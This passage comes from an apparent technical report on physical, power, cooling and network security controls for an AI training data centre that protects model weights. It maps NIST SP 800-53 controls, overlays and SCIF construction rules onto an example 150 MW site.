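NIST suggests treating related controls as a single capability, which here is keeping unapproved code off servers that hold the weights. The High baseline already contains two controls for this purpose: a list of approved programs (CM-7(5)) and a check of digital signatures before installation (SI-7(15)). Because the developer must implement both anyway, it cannot offer them as a substitute for the scans and has to add another measure.

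One solution is to start every compute server from a copy of the same read-only master image, which contains the operating system and approved software. The developer scans the master once a day instead of scanning 12,500 copies. Every week, the developer rebuilds each server from the master (SI-14, non-persistence) and checks that it starts correctly (SI-7(9)). Neither control is in any baseline. If a restart from a checkpoint takes 20 minutes, the weekly rebuild costs about $67,000 of computing, almost as much as scanning the whole cluster at once every day for a week. This approach saves little money, so the developer should justify it on security grounds.

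The record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirement changed | SI-3, periodic scans, for the compute servers only |
| Reason | A scanner would need administrator powers on every server that holds weights |
| Replacement | Daily scan of the master image; weekly rebuild (SI-14); startup check (SI-7(9)) |
| Why it is comparable | The scan covers every file that a server starts with, and the rebuild removes anything added later |
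| Risk that remains | Code that runs only in memory could last up to seven days; malicious code that an engineer has approved could get through |
| Test | Each quarter, place a harmless unapproved program on 50 servers and confirm that none runs it |
| Who accepts the risk | The developer's senior official, and the agency's official for the agency service |
| Review | Every year, after a failed test, and whenever the way of building the image changes |

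An assessor should examine the list of approved software most closely. If it includes a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, a server may run any script that someone gives it unless the list covers scripts too. Some file formats for saved models can also carry code that runs when a server loads the file. The developer should ban those formats on the compute servers or inspect the files before they enter the cluster.

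### Overlays an AI facility can start from

Two of the three candidate overlays come from NIST, which has finished one for high-performance computing (HPC) and is writing a series for AI systems. The third is from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers on defences against the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of that overlay. A fourth document, RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, is a non-federal alternative rather than an overlay.

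| Document | Status | Starting baseline | Scope | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-234, HPC overlay | Final, May 2026 | Moderate | High-performance computing, including AI training | The general threats behind Moderate |
| NIST's AI overlays | Outline in January 2026; completion planned for 2027 | Moderate | Using and developing AI systems | People who attack AI models, for example by poisoning data |
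| SL5 draft 0.1 | Preliminary draft, March 2026 | IL6, in the planned full version | Frontier AI developers; measures that take years to prepare | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |
| RAND's guide | Voluntary guidance | None | AI systems, phase by phase | Those who steal, tamper with or misuse models and data |

### Two official overlays built on Moderate

SP 800-234 is the closest official match to the example site's hardware. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) wrote it for systems with specialised processors, fast networks and complicated groups of users, and they count AI training among its uses. Its 17 authors include staff of national laboratories, NASA and university computing centres, who have to keep such machines secure and fast. NIST's release notice, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2026), gives the publication date as 4 May.

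The overlay tailors 60 controls, equal to about a fifth of the 287 items in the Moderate baseline, by adding guidance or discussion on how to apply them where high performance is a basic requirement. The High baseline contains everything in Moderate, so the developer of a High system can use this guidance too, but would still have to work out for itself how to apply High's 83 additions to an accelerator cluster. It should also check that advice written to protect performance on a Moderate system does not weaken a stricter High requirement.

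NIST's AI overlays focus more on AI models than on the hardware that runs them. In an annotated outline for a January workshop, NIST (2026) proposed five reports: an overview, followed by overlays for predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents. The predictive AI overlay has two use cases: predicting equipment failures to schedule repairs, as the example site might do for its chillers, and screening job applicants. The overlay for AI developers would matter more to the example site, but it comes later in the planned order.

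To build each overlay, NIST starts with its own classification of attacks on AI, finds the SP 800-53 controls that address them, and notes which of those controls an organisation should already have. It assumes that the organisation has rated its AI system Moderate and implemented the whole Moderate baseline. NIST described this assumption as open to revision and asked for alternatives. The assumption is reasonable for a benefits office that uses a chatbot, but the developer that holds the chatbot's weights may need the High baseline.

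The outline includes 11 sample controls. Five are already in Moderate, including AC-6 (least privilege), which NIST extends so that models and data pipelines, as well as people, get only the access they need. The other six, including SC-7(10) on preventing exfiltration, are in none of the three baselines. A developer that implements every control in High could therefore still lack controls that NIST is considering for ordinary business uses of AI. The outline changes the sample controls only slightly. It adds discussion to all 11 and a recommended parameter to RA-5 (vulnerability scanning), but no new requirements.

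NIST originally aimed to publish the first draft in the series for comment early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, it pushed that target back to the third quarter, ending on 30 June 2026, with more drafts to follow through 2027. NIST says the overlays are voluntary. An operator should check the latest draft of the relevant volume before relying on the outline.

### An overlay for the most capable attackers

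The SL5 draft starts from the attacker, which Thiergart and colleagues describe as an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with skills years ahead of public knowledge and a budget of up to $1 billion. They expect such an attack on a developer close to automating its own AI research, because its models would then be worth more for doing research than as products.

The task force formed in March 2025 and wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. About 100 people, including security engineers from AI developers and data centre companies, take part in its technical work. The draft's acknowledgements include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, though being listed does not mean they endorse everything in it.

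Because of that timetable, the draft makes an unusual selection of 43 controls, in 10 families, that an operator must begin work on years in advance. A developer cannot shield a building already full of servers, or add a security feature to a chip that the manufacturer has finished designing. The draft therefore omits most of what SL5 requires, and meeting all 43 controls would not bring a site to SL5. The full version is to build on IL6, and later revisions are to map one to the other.

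The draft is also much more specific about accelerators, the rooms that house them and network boundaries than about suppliers and how they develop and test their products. For ten controls on suppliers and their products, it mostly refers the reader to SP 800-161, NIST's guide to supply chain risk.

### How much of the SL5 draft is already in High

For a developer with a High system, the baseline already includes 21 of the 43 controls. The table sorts the 43 by the lowest NIST baseline that contains each one.

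| Lowest baseline | Number | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | PS-2, PS-3, PS-6, SA-4, SC-7, SC-13, SI-3, SR-10, SR-11 |
| Moderate | 6 | AC-4, CM-7(5), IA-3, SA-11, SC-8(1), SR-6 |
| High | 6 | SA-17, SA-21, SC-7(21), SI-7(15), SR-9, SR-9(1) |
| None | 22 | Listed in the next table |

Moving from Moderate to High adds 83 items to the baseline but only six of the SL5 controls. The real overlap is also smaller than these counts, because the SL5 draft often requires far more under the same label. In the High baseline, SC-7 lets a system connect to outside networks through managed points such as firewalls, while the draft prohibits outside connections. IA-3 requires devices to prove their identity but lets the operator choose which ones, while the draft specifies accelerators and calls for the proof to come from the chip itself. The developer would therefore have to revise the baseline's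 versions of the 21 shared controls.

Most of the 22 controls outside the High baseline assume that an attacker may already control something an ordinary system trusts.

| What an ordinary system might trust | SL5 controls outside High |
|---|---|
| One authorised person | AC-3(2), PE-2(3), PE-3(8), PM-12 |
| One supplier, or the parts it delivers | SA-20, SC-29, SR-3(1), SR-3(3), SR-5(2), SR-13 |
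| A server's software and firmware | SC-28(3), SC-49, SI-7(9), SI-7(10) |
| Cables, signals and devices in the room | PE-19(1), SC-8(5), SC-15(3) |
| Traffic between parts of the network | SC-7(10), SC-32 |
| Data from outside | AC-4(9), AC-4(15), SI-3(10) |

PM-12, the insider threat programme, applies across an organisation, so a federal agency may already have one. SR-13, a supplier inventory, comes from SP 800-161 and is not in the SP 800-53 catalogue.

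The IL6 starting point would already include some of the 22. FedRAMP High, one of its layers, includes SC-7(10), and according to Thiergart and colleagues, CNSSI 1253 calls for startup checks (SI-7(9)) on every component that supports them. A developer that prepares for SL5 from NIST High therefore has more to add than the draft assumes.

### RAND's guide as an alternative

A developer without federal customers may prefer a list it can use without learning the SP 800-53 catalogue, such as RAND's guide, which follows the life of an AI system. The design phase alone has 36 controls covering algorithms, computing equipment, data and staff, each with a sentence or two on why it matters.

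The guide is much easier to read than SP 800-53, and in places more definite. It sets a 90-day retention period for camera footage and access logs from compute facilities, where NIST would leave the period to the operator. Elsewhere it is harder to apply. One control calls for a firewall that scans every request and response for signs of attack, which is feasible at the AI gateway but probably not between accelerators. Another restricts sensitive data by security clearance, but a private company cannot grant government clearances, so it would have to use its own vetting levels.

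RAND uses its own labels, such as COP.PIS-2 for the cameras. If the developer later wins agency work, someone will have to match each label to an SP 800-53 control and find out what is missing. The guide is a good checklist for a small team designing its first cluster. The example site already serves an agency, so it would get more use from the guide as a cross-check on its High plan.

### An overlay or a new standard

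The Foundation for American Innovation reached its recommendation to start from the High baseline by checking whether the assumptions behind widely used standards hold in AI training clusters. Besides SP 800-53, it examined SP 800-171, the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, the SOC 2 audit and the Cloud Security Alliance's control lists. For each, it asked which assumptions about system design, and about where staff can monitor and block traffic, fail to hold in a cluster. It concluded that developers must currently either treat a cluster like an ordinary data centre or improvise controls that nobody has a consistent way to assess.

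The foundation's analysis covers facilities with one owner and one tenant that only train models. The example site has a separate landlord and also answers prompts for an agency, so it has problems the foundation set aside, such as dividing duties in a lease. The advice still applies, and the exceptions to document are the places where accelerator networks and management networks need a compensating control or a "translation" (a different way to serve the same purpose). The foundation presents this approach as an interim measure until an AI-specific standard exists, but it also wants overlays to be the main means of standardisation.

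The main argument for an overlay is practical. Thiergart and colleagues chose the format because high-security organisations already use SP 800-53, and because an overlay shows only what differs from the baseline. At the example site, the agency's assessor will examine the doors, accounts and logs under SP 800-53 in any case, and an overlay adds entries to the same plan. No assessors yet exist for a separate standard, which would probably also require a second plan and a second audit of the same doors.

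The SL5 draft shows a weakness in the overlay format. It leaves NIST's control text unchanged and puts most of its own demands in supplemental guidance. Under SC-7(10), for example, its central demand, a hardware limit on how fast data can leave, appears only in the guidance. An assessor who tested only NIST's control text could pass a site without that limit. Overlay writers should put essential demands in the requirement or a parameter. NIST's outline for its AI overlays allows both kinds of change, though its first samples barely use them.

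Some needs do not fit the catalogue. Thiergart and colleagues devote a separate chapter to construction rules for secure rooms because they found no direct equivalent in SP 800-53. The foundation also wants a common vocabulary for incidents such as stolen weights and tampered checkpoints, so that operators can prepare a response to each. A new standard could cover these subjects from the start without inheriting assumptions from office computing. But it would have to restate hundreds of ordinary safeguards, and the hardware could change before its drafters agreed on a text.

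An overlay on High is the better choice for now. If the catalogue lacks a control that operators need, they can ask NIST to add it. NIST invited suggestions for new controls in its January outline, and its 2025 update showed that it can add them without rewriting the catalogue. The developer at the example site could begin with the 370 entries in its High plan, attach the guidance from SP 800-234 where it fits, and record a decision on each of the 22 SL5 controls that High lacks. It should decide on the controls that affect the building and the chips first, before it signs its next lease or hardware order.

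## Securing the building, power and cooling

Operators need to choose physical controls early because they can take much longer to change than a firewall rule. Moving a wall in a leased data centre may take months and require the landlord's consent. Most physical controls belong to the PE family, which covers intruders as well as failures of power, cooling and plumbing. SP 800-53 doesn't arrange these controls by location, so the operator has to work out which ones apply at each door.

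### From the fence to the rack

The table lists controls from the site boundary inward. All are in the High baseline except PE-3(4), which requires lockable casings around equipment.

| Layer | Main controls | What to install | Record it produces | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | PE-3, PE-16 | Fence, vehicle gate, guards, cameras | Vehicles and deliveries, in and out | Guards leave the gate open for a line of trucks |
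| Building shell | PE-3, PE-6(1), PE-8 | Reception desk; locks and alarms on outer doors, roof hatches and loading docks | Badge events, alarms, visitors and their escorts | Someone props open a door at the loading dock |
| Data hall | PE-3(1), PE-6(4) | Reader that checks a badge and a PIN or fingerprint; cameras | Every entry and exit, by name | Two people enter on one badge |
| Cage | PE-3(1), PE-4 | Steel mesh from the concrete floor to the structural ceiling; protected cable routes | Entries, matched to work orders | The mesh stops at a false ceiling or raised floor |
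| Rack | PE-3(4), PE-16 | Individual locks and door sensors | Rack openings; serial numbers of parts removed | One key opens every rack |

Cages make most sense around storage, management servers and the main network switches, because an intruder could do far more damage there than at a single compute server.

The most important records at the rack are those for drives. If each of the 12,500 servers has eight drives and 1 per cent of them fail in a year, technicians remove about three failed drives a day, any one of which could be large enough to hold the whole model. The developer should record each drive's serial number when the drive leaves the rack and again when it is destroyed, and investigate any number that appears only once.

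Many buildings log entries but not exits, because people leave by pushing a bar. Without exit records, a guard who sees a rack-door alarm at night can't tell from the log whether anyone is supposed to be in the hall. PE-3 covers exits as well as entries, so the developer should fit readers on both sides of the hall doors, though emergency exits must still open freely.

### Building while the cluster is running

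Large sites often start operating before construction is finished. Suppose the example site has ten halls, and the developer trains models in six while builders finish the other four. If 800 builders arrive between six and seven in the morning and each identity check takes 30 seconds, the gate needs seven lanes. With only two, clearing the queue would take more than three hours, and guards would soon start letting people in unchecked.

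SP 800-53 has no control devoted to construction sites. The rules for SCIFs, which the US government accredits to handle its most closely held intelligence, are a better model. Under the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), a site security manager writes a construction security plan, which the government's accrediting official must approve before the building contract is awarded. During a renovation, barriers must keep workers away from operational areas and block their view of them. The plan may also provide for random searches and vehicle inspections.

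The specification states a preference for US companies using US citizens, though it also allows permanent residents and some others with protected status. A private developer should get legal advice before copying that preference, because US law restricts hiring by citizenship unless a statute or government contract requires it.

*Concept to Clearance* (Brown, Ramirez and Bonham, 2026) lists neighbouring spaces, control of drawings, and the purchase, shipping and storage of materials among the subjects of such a plan. The three, who work at the engineering firm AECOM, advise designers to have contractors build to the drawings, not to "ICD 705". A contractor given only the name of the standard would have to guess how to seal a particular pipe.

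Pipes and cables for the new halls should go around the live ones. The SCIF specification bars utilities that serve other areas from crossing a SCIF unless the accrediting official approves. The same rule would help here, because a water main through a live hall gives plumbers a reason to enter it for years.

Temporary arrangements are the other common problem. A contractor may fit a mobile-phone modem to a chiller so that the manufacturer can adjust it remotely, or mask a door alarm that keeps sounding during deliveries. The SCIF specification requires the monitoring station to show that a sensor is masked for as long as it stays masked. Anything the builders leave behind will be inside the boundary once the network is live. Before connecting a finished hall to the cluster, the developer should therefore remove temporary network equipment, cancel builders' badges, change the locks, search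 above ceilings and below floors, and test every alarm.

### What SCIF construction adds

Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705 sets the policy for SCIFs, and the specification supplies the construction details. The latest version in general use appears to be 1.5.1, dated 26 July 2021, which Brown and colleagues still linked to in March 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) refers to a "new ICD-705" with new TEMPEST measures, which stop eavesdroppers reading information in a machine's electromagnetic or power-line emissions. But the 2021 specification already provides for TEMPEST measures where a government specialist recommends them.

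A January 2025 memo from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence ended reaccreditation of older facilities under previous standards and required upgrades by 31 December 2028, according to Brown and colleagues. *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026), a Security Industry Association guest post by a Honeywell facilities security manager, puts the cost of a compliant area at several times that of ordinary office space.

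A SCIF has a continuous perimeter, so the floor, ceiling, doors and pipe openings must be as secure as the walls. The suggested standard wall has three layers of wallboard, each five-eighths of an inch thick, on metal or wooden studs. Builders seal it at top and bottom and finish it from the true floor to the true ceiling, so nobody can climb over it above the ceiling tiles. Some facilities add steel mesh or plywood to resist forced entry. Existing concrete or brick walls can be used if they are strong enough. Any vent or duct opening larger than 96 square inches (about 620 square centimetres) needs fixed bars or a grille unless one side measures less than six inches.

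The perimeter must also muffle sound. The usual rating is Sound Transmission Class 45, at which someone outside may faintly hear loud speech but can't understand it. Rooms with amplified sound, such as those for video conferences, need Class 50.

An intrusion detection system protects the SCIF whenever it is unoccupied. Motion sensors cover the inside, and a switch on each door must trigger before the door opens by more than its own thickness. The system needs 24 hours of backup power and a test every six months.

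Required response times within the United States depend on how the facility stores its secrets. In closed storage, where staff lock material in approved safes, guards must respond within 15 minutes. In open storage, where material can stay outside a safe, guards must respond within five minutes, or 15 if the site has "security in depth", meaning outer layers likely to detect an intruder early. A running server can't sit in a locked safe, so a data hall corresponds to open storage.

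Even a five-minute response may be too slow. Suppose an intruder needs three minutes to get from the fence to a storage rack, one minute to pull out a drive and two minutes to get back over the fence. Guards have six minutes if the fence sets off the first alarm, but only three if the rack does, which makes a five-minute response too slow. A 15-minute response is too slow in both cases unless walls and locks delay the intruder by at least nine more minutes. The developer should time a rehearsed break-in before relying on the 15-minute limit.

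### Red and Black Zones

The SL5 draft adapts SCIF construction to protect a private company's models and secrets, with the company's own security chief or site security manager replacing the government's accrediting official. Any system with network access to the protected information must be in a hardened area, called a Red Zone. A Black Zone has no network path to that information. The rule also applies outside the data halls, so a researcher logging in from San Francisco must sit in a Red Zone and couldn't work from an ordinary flat.

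Thiergart and colleagues require an access control vestibule at every Red Zone entrance and exit. This is a small space between two interlocking doors, with sensors that detect a second person. It works well for staff but not for a loaded rack, which can weigh more than a tonne and may not fit inside. The example site would need a larger vestibule for equipment. Fire exits need a design that the local fire authority accepts, because an interlock must not trap people.

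At least two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone at all times, and anyone without the highest internal clearance needs an escort. The staffing required depends on how the developer reads "at all times". If the rule means only that nobody works alone, each repair takes two people instead of one. If every zone needs two people around the clock, one zone takes 336 staff hours a week, or more than eight full-time employees before allowing for holidays and sickness. Ten halls with separate zones would need more than 80 employees, which is a good reason to put several halls inside one perimeter.

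The draft bans wireless devices from Red Zones, including phones and the wireless leak detectors that some cooling contractors install. It also bans cameras and microphones, but it does so in a control about collaborative equipment such as video-conferencing systems, so it is unclear whether the ban covers a wired security camera in a server aisle. A developer could avoid the question by putting cameras outside the doors and using door and rack sensors inside, but it would have no footage of what a technician did at the rack.

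Systems that process the protected models also need shielded racks built to NSA 94-106, a National Security Agency specification for enclosures that block radio signals. Over most of its frequency range, that specification calls for 100 decibels of attenuation, where

attenuation in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(power without the shield ÷ power with it)

Attenuation of 100 decibels cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. The ICD 705 specification has a TEMPEST specialist determine whether a SCIF needs shielding, after considering the site and its surroundings, rather than requiring 100 decibels for every SCIF. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* (In Compliance Magazine) reports growing confusion in the industry over SCIF design and performance requirements, so a developer should specify the attenuation it wants in its contracts rather than ask for a room "built to SCIF standards".

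An encryption key is a more plausible target for this kind of spying than the model itself. If an eavesdropper could recover 1,000 bits a second from a machine's emissions, collecting 2 terabytes of weights would take about 500 years, while collecting a 256-bit key would take about a quarter of a second. The eavesdropper would still need a copy of the encrypted file, but shielding the equipment that handles keys is a sensible place to start.

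### Whether the rules fit a 150 MW building

The SCIF rules were written for spaces where people read, talk and work at computers. Their door, alarm and construction requirements transfer well to an AI facility. Soundproofing is less useful because people don't hold confidential meetings in noisy server halls, and the specification's chapter on sound says it isn't meant to stop deliberate technical interception. It also exempts doors from the acoustic requirement where the space is a declared non-discussion area. Thiergart and colleagues nevertheless apply sound ratings to Red Zones in general. A developer that isn't bound by either document could spend the soundproofing money on the control rooms and offices where people discuss the model.

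Cooling is harder. Suppose the equipment in the example site's halls uses 120 of the building's 150 megawatts. Nearly all of those 120 megawatts become heat. The table compares removing that heat with water and with outside air, assuming each warms by 10°C and moves at 3 metres a second.

| | Water | Air |
|---|---|---|
| Flow needed | About 2.9 cubic metres a second | About 10,000 cubic metres a second |
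| Total opening for the incoming flow | About 1 square metre | About 3,300 square metres |

The return flow needs an equal area of openings. The SCIF specification would allow the air openings, since it sets no maximum size, but the builder would have to fit thousands of square metres of bars or grilles and provide ways to inspect them. If the hall also needed radio shielding, every opening would need a metal honeycomb that lets air through but blocks radio waves.

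A better design keeps the air inside the secure perimeter and carries heat out in water. Some of the water can go directly to the accelerators, and the rest to coils that cool the air in the hall. An intruder can't get in through a full water pipe, but metal pipes can conduct signals out of the building, so they may need grounding or a non-conductive section where they cross the perimeter.

Electricity creates a conflict between secrecy and reliability. The specification advises, but does not strictly require, that power enter a SCIF at a single point, which is easier to inspect and filter. A data centre operator usually wants two supplies on separate routes, so that one accident doesn't cut both. A Red Zone with two well-protected entries seems the better choice for a hall that runs all day. The filters that keep signals off the power lines must also be far larger than usual. A 12-megawatt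 hall supplied at 480 volts draws about 14,400 amperes on each of three phases, whereas an ordinary shielded room may need a few hundred.

The shield can enclose each rack or a whole hall. If the site has four servers to a rack, it has 3,125 racks, and shielding them individually would mean fitting each with its own door seals, power filters and cooling connections. Every repair would break a seal. One shield around a hall avoids most of that but has to be built into the walls, floor and ceiling. In open air, moving a receiver from 1 metre away to 100 metres away cuts the signal's power by a factor of 10,000, or 40 decibels. A fence that keeps strangers 100 metres from the halls could therefore justify a weaker shield, though it would not weaken signals that travel along a cable.

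Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether racks need the full NSA specification or a reduced one, whether systems that hold the weights should have their own rack, room or building, and how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that Red Zones share. Builders can't wait for all the answers, because shielding may be hard to add later. Holland & Knight warns that many existing SCIFs may need a complete rebuild to add it. A developer planning a hall now could shield a small room for keys and management equipment, and leave enough floor strength and space around the main halls to add more shielding later.

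Factory-built data halls might shorten the work, but the National Counterintelligence and Security Center cautions that manufacturers may be wrong when they claim their modular units meet SCIF standards without modification.

### Power and cooling as targets

The power and cooling controls serve both continuity and security, because a pump failure can stop the servers whether it is accidental or deliberate. PE-9 requires the operator to protect power equipment and cabling from damage. At the example site, that includes the substation, even if it stands outside the main fence and belongs to the electricity company. A large transformer can take more than a year to replace. No baseline includes PE-9(1), which calls for redundant cables on separate routes, but the developer should consider it for any hall that must keep running.

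Some safety equipment can become a target. PE-10 requires emergency switches that cut power, and PE-15 requires valves that stop water. Both must be easy for staff to reach, but anyone else who reached them could halt a training run in seconds. A cover and an alarm on each power switch help guard against misuse without delaying staff in a real emergency. For water, separate valves on each row of racks let staff stop a leak without shutting off cooling to the whole hall.

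PE-14 requires the operator to keep temperature, humidity and other conditions within limits it chooses, and to monitor them. For liquid-cooled servers, the limits should cover the coolant's temperature, pressure and flow. An attacker might raise the coolant temperature by a few degrees and alter the displayed reading to hide the change. Accelerators slow down when they get too hot, and a 10 per cent slowdown across the site would waste $480,000 of computing a day. The developer should compare readings from the servers' own temperature sensors with those from the cooling system, and treat a persistent difference as a sign of a possible fault or attack.

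### Backup power at the example site

PE-11 covers the first minutes of a power cut. The High baseline adds PE-11(1), which covers minimum operations during a long outage. The developer has to decide whether those operations include model training.

Suppose a full checkpoint takes up 30 terabytes, because it stores the training software's working values as well as the weights. If storage can accept 500 gigabytes a second, saving it takes one minute. The developer allows another four minutes to stop the servers in order. Batteries that carry the whole building for those five minutes must supply 12.5 megawatt-hours:

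150 MW × 5/60 hours = 12.5 MWh

The developer could then run only the essential 5-megawatt load, which includes storage, doors and cameras, or start enough generators to continue training. The table compares the two plans for an eight-hour outage, using 3-megawatt generators at an invented price of $1 million per megawatt.

| | Save a checkpoint and shut down | Keep the whole cluster running |
|---|---|---|
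| Battery energy for the first five minutes | 12.5 MWh | 12.5 MWh |
| Load after that | 5 MW | 150 MW |
| Generators, including spares | 3 | 55 |
| Cost of generators | $9 million | $165 million |
| Diesel per day | About 32,000 litres | About 970,000 litres |
| Computing lost, with four hours to restart | $2.4 million | None, if enough generators start |

Keeping everything running costs $156 million more and saves $2.4 million per outage, so the site would need 65 such outages to recover the money. In a long outage, it would also need more than 30 fuel tankers a day, and guards would have to inspect each one. For a training cluster, shutting down is the better plan unless the local grid is very unreliable.

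The agency's service could justify a middle course. Running it on 200 servers takes about 2.4 megawatts including cooling, which brings the load to 7.4 megawatts, and one more generator would cover that.

If the developer already saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, saving one more when the power fails would preserve 15 minutes of work on average, worth $50,000. Batteries large enough for 150 megawatts would be hard to justify on that basis alone. A stronger reason for them is that an abrupt stop can corrupt stored files or damage equipment, especially if coolant stops flowing while the chips are still hot. A developer that can show its compute servers tolerate an abrupt stop might seek to limit the batteries to storage, pumps and management systems. It would need to record that as a tailoring decision under PE-11, and the approving official could refuse.

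The physical defences need power even if training stops, because an intruder could cut the supply to disable a badge reader or camera. When power fails, entrances should stay locked from the outside but still let people inside get out. The developer should test this by disconnecting the normal supply at a planned time and trying the doors, because a battery that powers the door controller may not power the network switch that connects it to the guards.

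### Protecting the building's control systems

The OT computers that run pumps, chillers and generators may stay in service for decades, and an update or security scan that would be harmless on an office computer can stop a pump. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, SP 800-82 Revision 3, addresses these differences and includes an overlay that adapts the Low, Moderate and High baselines to OT. The overlay suits the example site, which treats its building controls as a separate Moderate system.

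The developer and landlord should start by listing every controller and every outside connection. The SCIF specification similarly requires the facility's records to identify external connections to its building systems, including those for remote monitoring. The chiller manufacturer often turns out to have a permanent connection for diagnosing faults. The landlord should keep that connection closed by default and open it only for agreed work, through a monitored computer that requires each technician to log in individually.

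The building network should be separate from the cluster's. A one-way device can send building readings and alarms to the cluster without allowing any commands back. If the cluster must send the chillers advance warning of a heavier load, the developer should permit only that message and have the chiller controller reject values outside a safe range.

The operator also needs a way to run the building after an attack. Staff should keep offline copies of the controllers' programs and settings, and practise starting pumps by hand. SI-17, which is not in any baseline, requires fail-safe procedures when specified failures occur. At the example site, a cooling controller that loses its network connection might hold its last safe setting while the servers reduce their load. If it shut down automatically every time a message was lost, an attacker would have an easy way to stop the cluster.

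NIST does not appear to have published separate guidance on the buildings and OT of AI data centres, the subjects that Guo and Tomlinson left to a related initiative, and its nearest projects are broader. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) began a revision of SP 800-82 in January, and NIST expected to release a draft later in the year. Another project, which NIST (2026) describes as a multi-year effort, is meant to identify cybersecurity controls for different types of building at different security levels. Until one of these produces more specific guidance, SP 800-82 Revision 3 is the official starting point, and the developer and landlord will have to work out for themselves how it applies to a liquid-cooled cluster.

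## Securing the accelerators, network fabric and management systems

Many technical controls depend on a firewall inspecting the traffic between machines and on security software watching a server through its operating system. In an AI cluster, accelerators exchange data too fast to inspect, a baseboard management controller (BMC) can change a server without going through its operating system, and the model weights sit in accelerator memory that ordinary security software doesn't monitor. SP 800-53 still applies to these parts, but the operator has to implement many of its controls elsewhere.

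Guo and Tomlinson list the main threats to the computing environment and recommend basic defences. Their draft doesn't assign SP 800-53 controls to either, so the right-hand column below gives only one possible mapping.

| Threat | What the draft recommends | Controls that could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Altered firmware in servers, BMCs and accelerators | Hardware that verifies software before running it | SI-7(9), SI-7(10), SI-7(15) |
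| Stolen credentials and movement between machines | "Zero trust": check every user, device and application continuously | IA-2, IA-3, AC-6 |
| Data leaking between tenants | Confidential computing | SC-4, SC-39, SC-49 |
| Malicious prompts, and mass queries used to train a copy of the model | Screen prompts; log queries and answers | SI-10, SI-4, AU-2 |
| Requests designed to exhaust the service | Enough capacity in the access zone | SC-5 |
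| An unapproved model going into service | Human approval of critical actions | CM-3, AC-3(2) |
| Chips that give wrong results without reporting an error | Software checks, hardware screening, redundancy | No close match in High |

The developer has to adapt zero trust somewhat here, because authenticating every message between accelerators would slow them down. It can instead check each server before the server joins a job.

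### The network between accelerators

During training, accelerators repeatedly combine their results in large bursts of traffic. Within a server or rack, the traffic uses links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. The network between racks usually relies on remote direct memory access (RDMA), which moves data between machines' memories without involving their operating systems. A firewall running on a server therefore doesn't inspect RDMA traffic. An intruder on one server could use the network to attack others, and someone who tapped a cable could collect pieces of the model.

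If each accelerator at the example site has a 400-gigabit port on the network between racks, the ports can together send 40 petabits a second. With firewalls that could each inspect 1 terabit a second, the developer would need 40,000 of them, and each would delay traffic that thousands of accelerators were waiting for.

SC-7 doesn't require this, because it calls for monitoring and control only at the system's external connections and at "key" internal ones, which the operator chooses. As with SC-7(21), the developer can inspect traffic at the edge of the accelerator network, where data passes to storage, the AI gateway and the management zone.

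It can divide the network inside that edge into partitions. When the scheduler starts a job, the software that configures the switches puts the job's servers into one partition, and the switches drop any traffic addressed outside it. The agency's service might have a permanent partition of 200 servers.

For SI-4, which covers monitoring, the developer can collect counts from switches and network cards instead of copying the traffic. The counts show how much data each port sent to each address. A training run repeats nearly the same exchange at every step, so a server that starts sending data to an unfamiliar address should stand out. Newer network hardware can do some of this work. According to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*, NVIDIA says its DOCA software can isolate tenants, detect threats and encrypt traffic at up to 800 gigabits a second.

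The High baseline also includes SC-8(1), which requires encryption of data in transit, even over cables inside a locked hall. A developer whose accelerators can't encrypt their links would need to record a compensating control, such as the protected cable routes covered by PE-4. Thiergart and colleagues require encryption on every link between accelerators in a Weight Enclave, the isolated part of the network where systems may access protected weights.

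Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how encrypting NVLink affects performance on four NVIDIA B200 accelerators. Bandwidth fell by 11 to 18 per cent, and the delay for small writes rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. They report a loss of about 10 per cent for combined operations, the kind that training uses, but the speeds in their table imply a loss of 13 to 16 per cent. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimated that encrypting all the NVLink traffic of an H100, an older NVIDIA chip, would take about 3 per cent of its computing power. That rough estimate covers the arithmetic involved, not lost bandwidth, so the two results don't conflict.

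Links between buildings need stronger protection, because an attacker may be able to reach the cable. The SL5 draft requires at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

Encryption protects data from an intruder who taps a cable, but not from one who compromises a server, because the server holds the keys. It also hides traffic from monitoring tools, so the developer should apply SI-4(10), which covers the visibility of encrypted traffic, at the edge of the accelerator network. An intruder inside a partition can still attack the other servers running the same job, and might hide a slow transfer of stolen data among the normal bursts of traffic. The remaining defence against theft is then to limit outbound traffic.

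### BMCs, firmware and the scheduler

Guo and Tomlinson cite research on BMCs that found leaked credentials, insecure remote interfaces and ways to move from a BMC into the server it controls. An intruder could then alter the UEFI, the firmware that starts a server before its operating system loads. Malicious code there can survive the usual ways of cleaning an infected server, such as reinstalling the operating system, replacing the drive or doing a factory reset.

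The scheduler, commonly Slurm or Kubernetes, assigns jobs to servers and is nearly as powerful. Anyone who can start a job with administrator rights on any server can probably read the model weights on that server.

The developer should begin by giving the BMCs their own switches. The switches should let each BMC communicate only with the management servers, so that an intruder who takes over one BMC can't move directly to another. Administrators should enter this network through a few closely monitored computers. The developer should also restrict the internal connection between each BMC and its server's operating system, because someone with administrator rights on the server could use it to attack the BMC.

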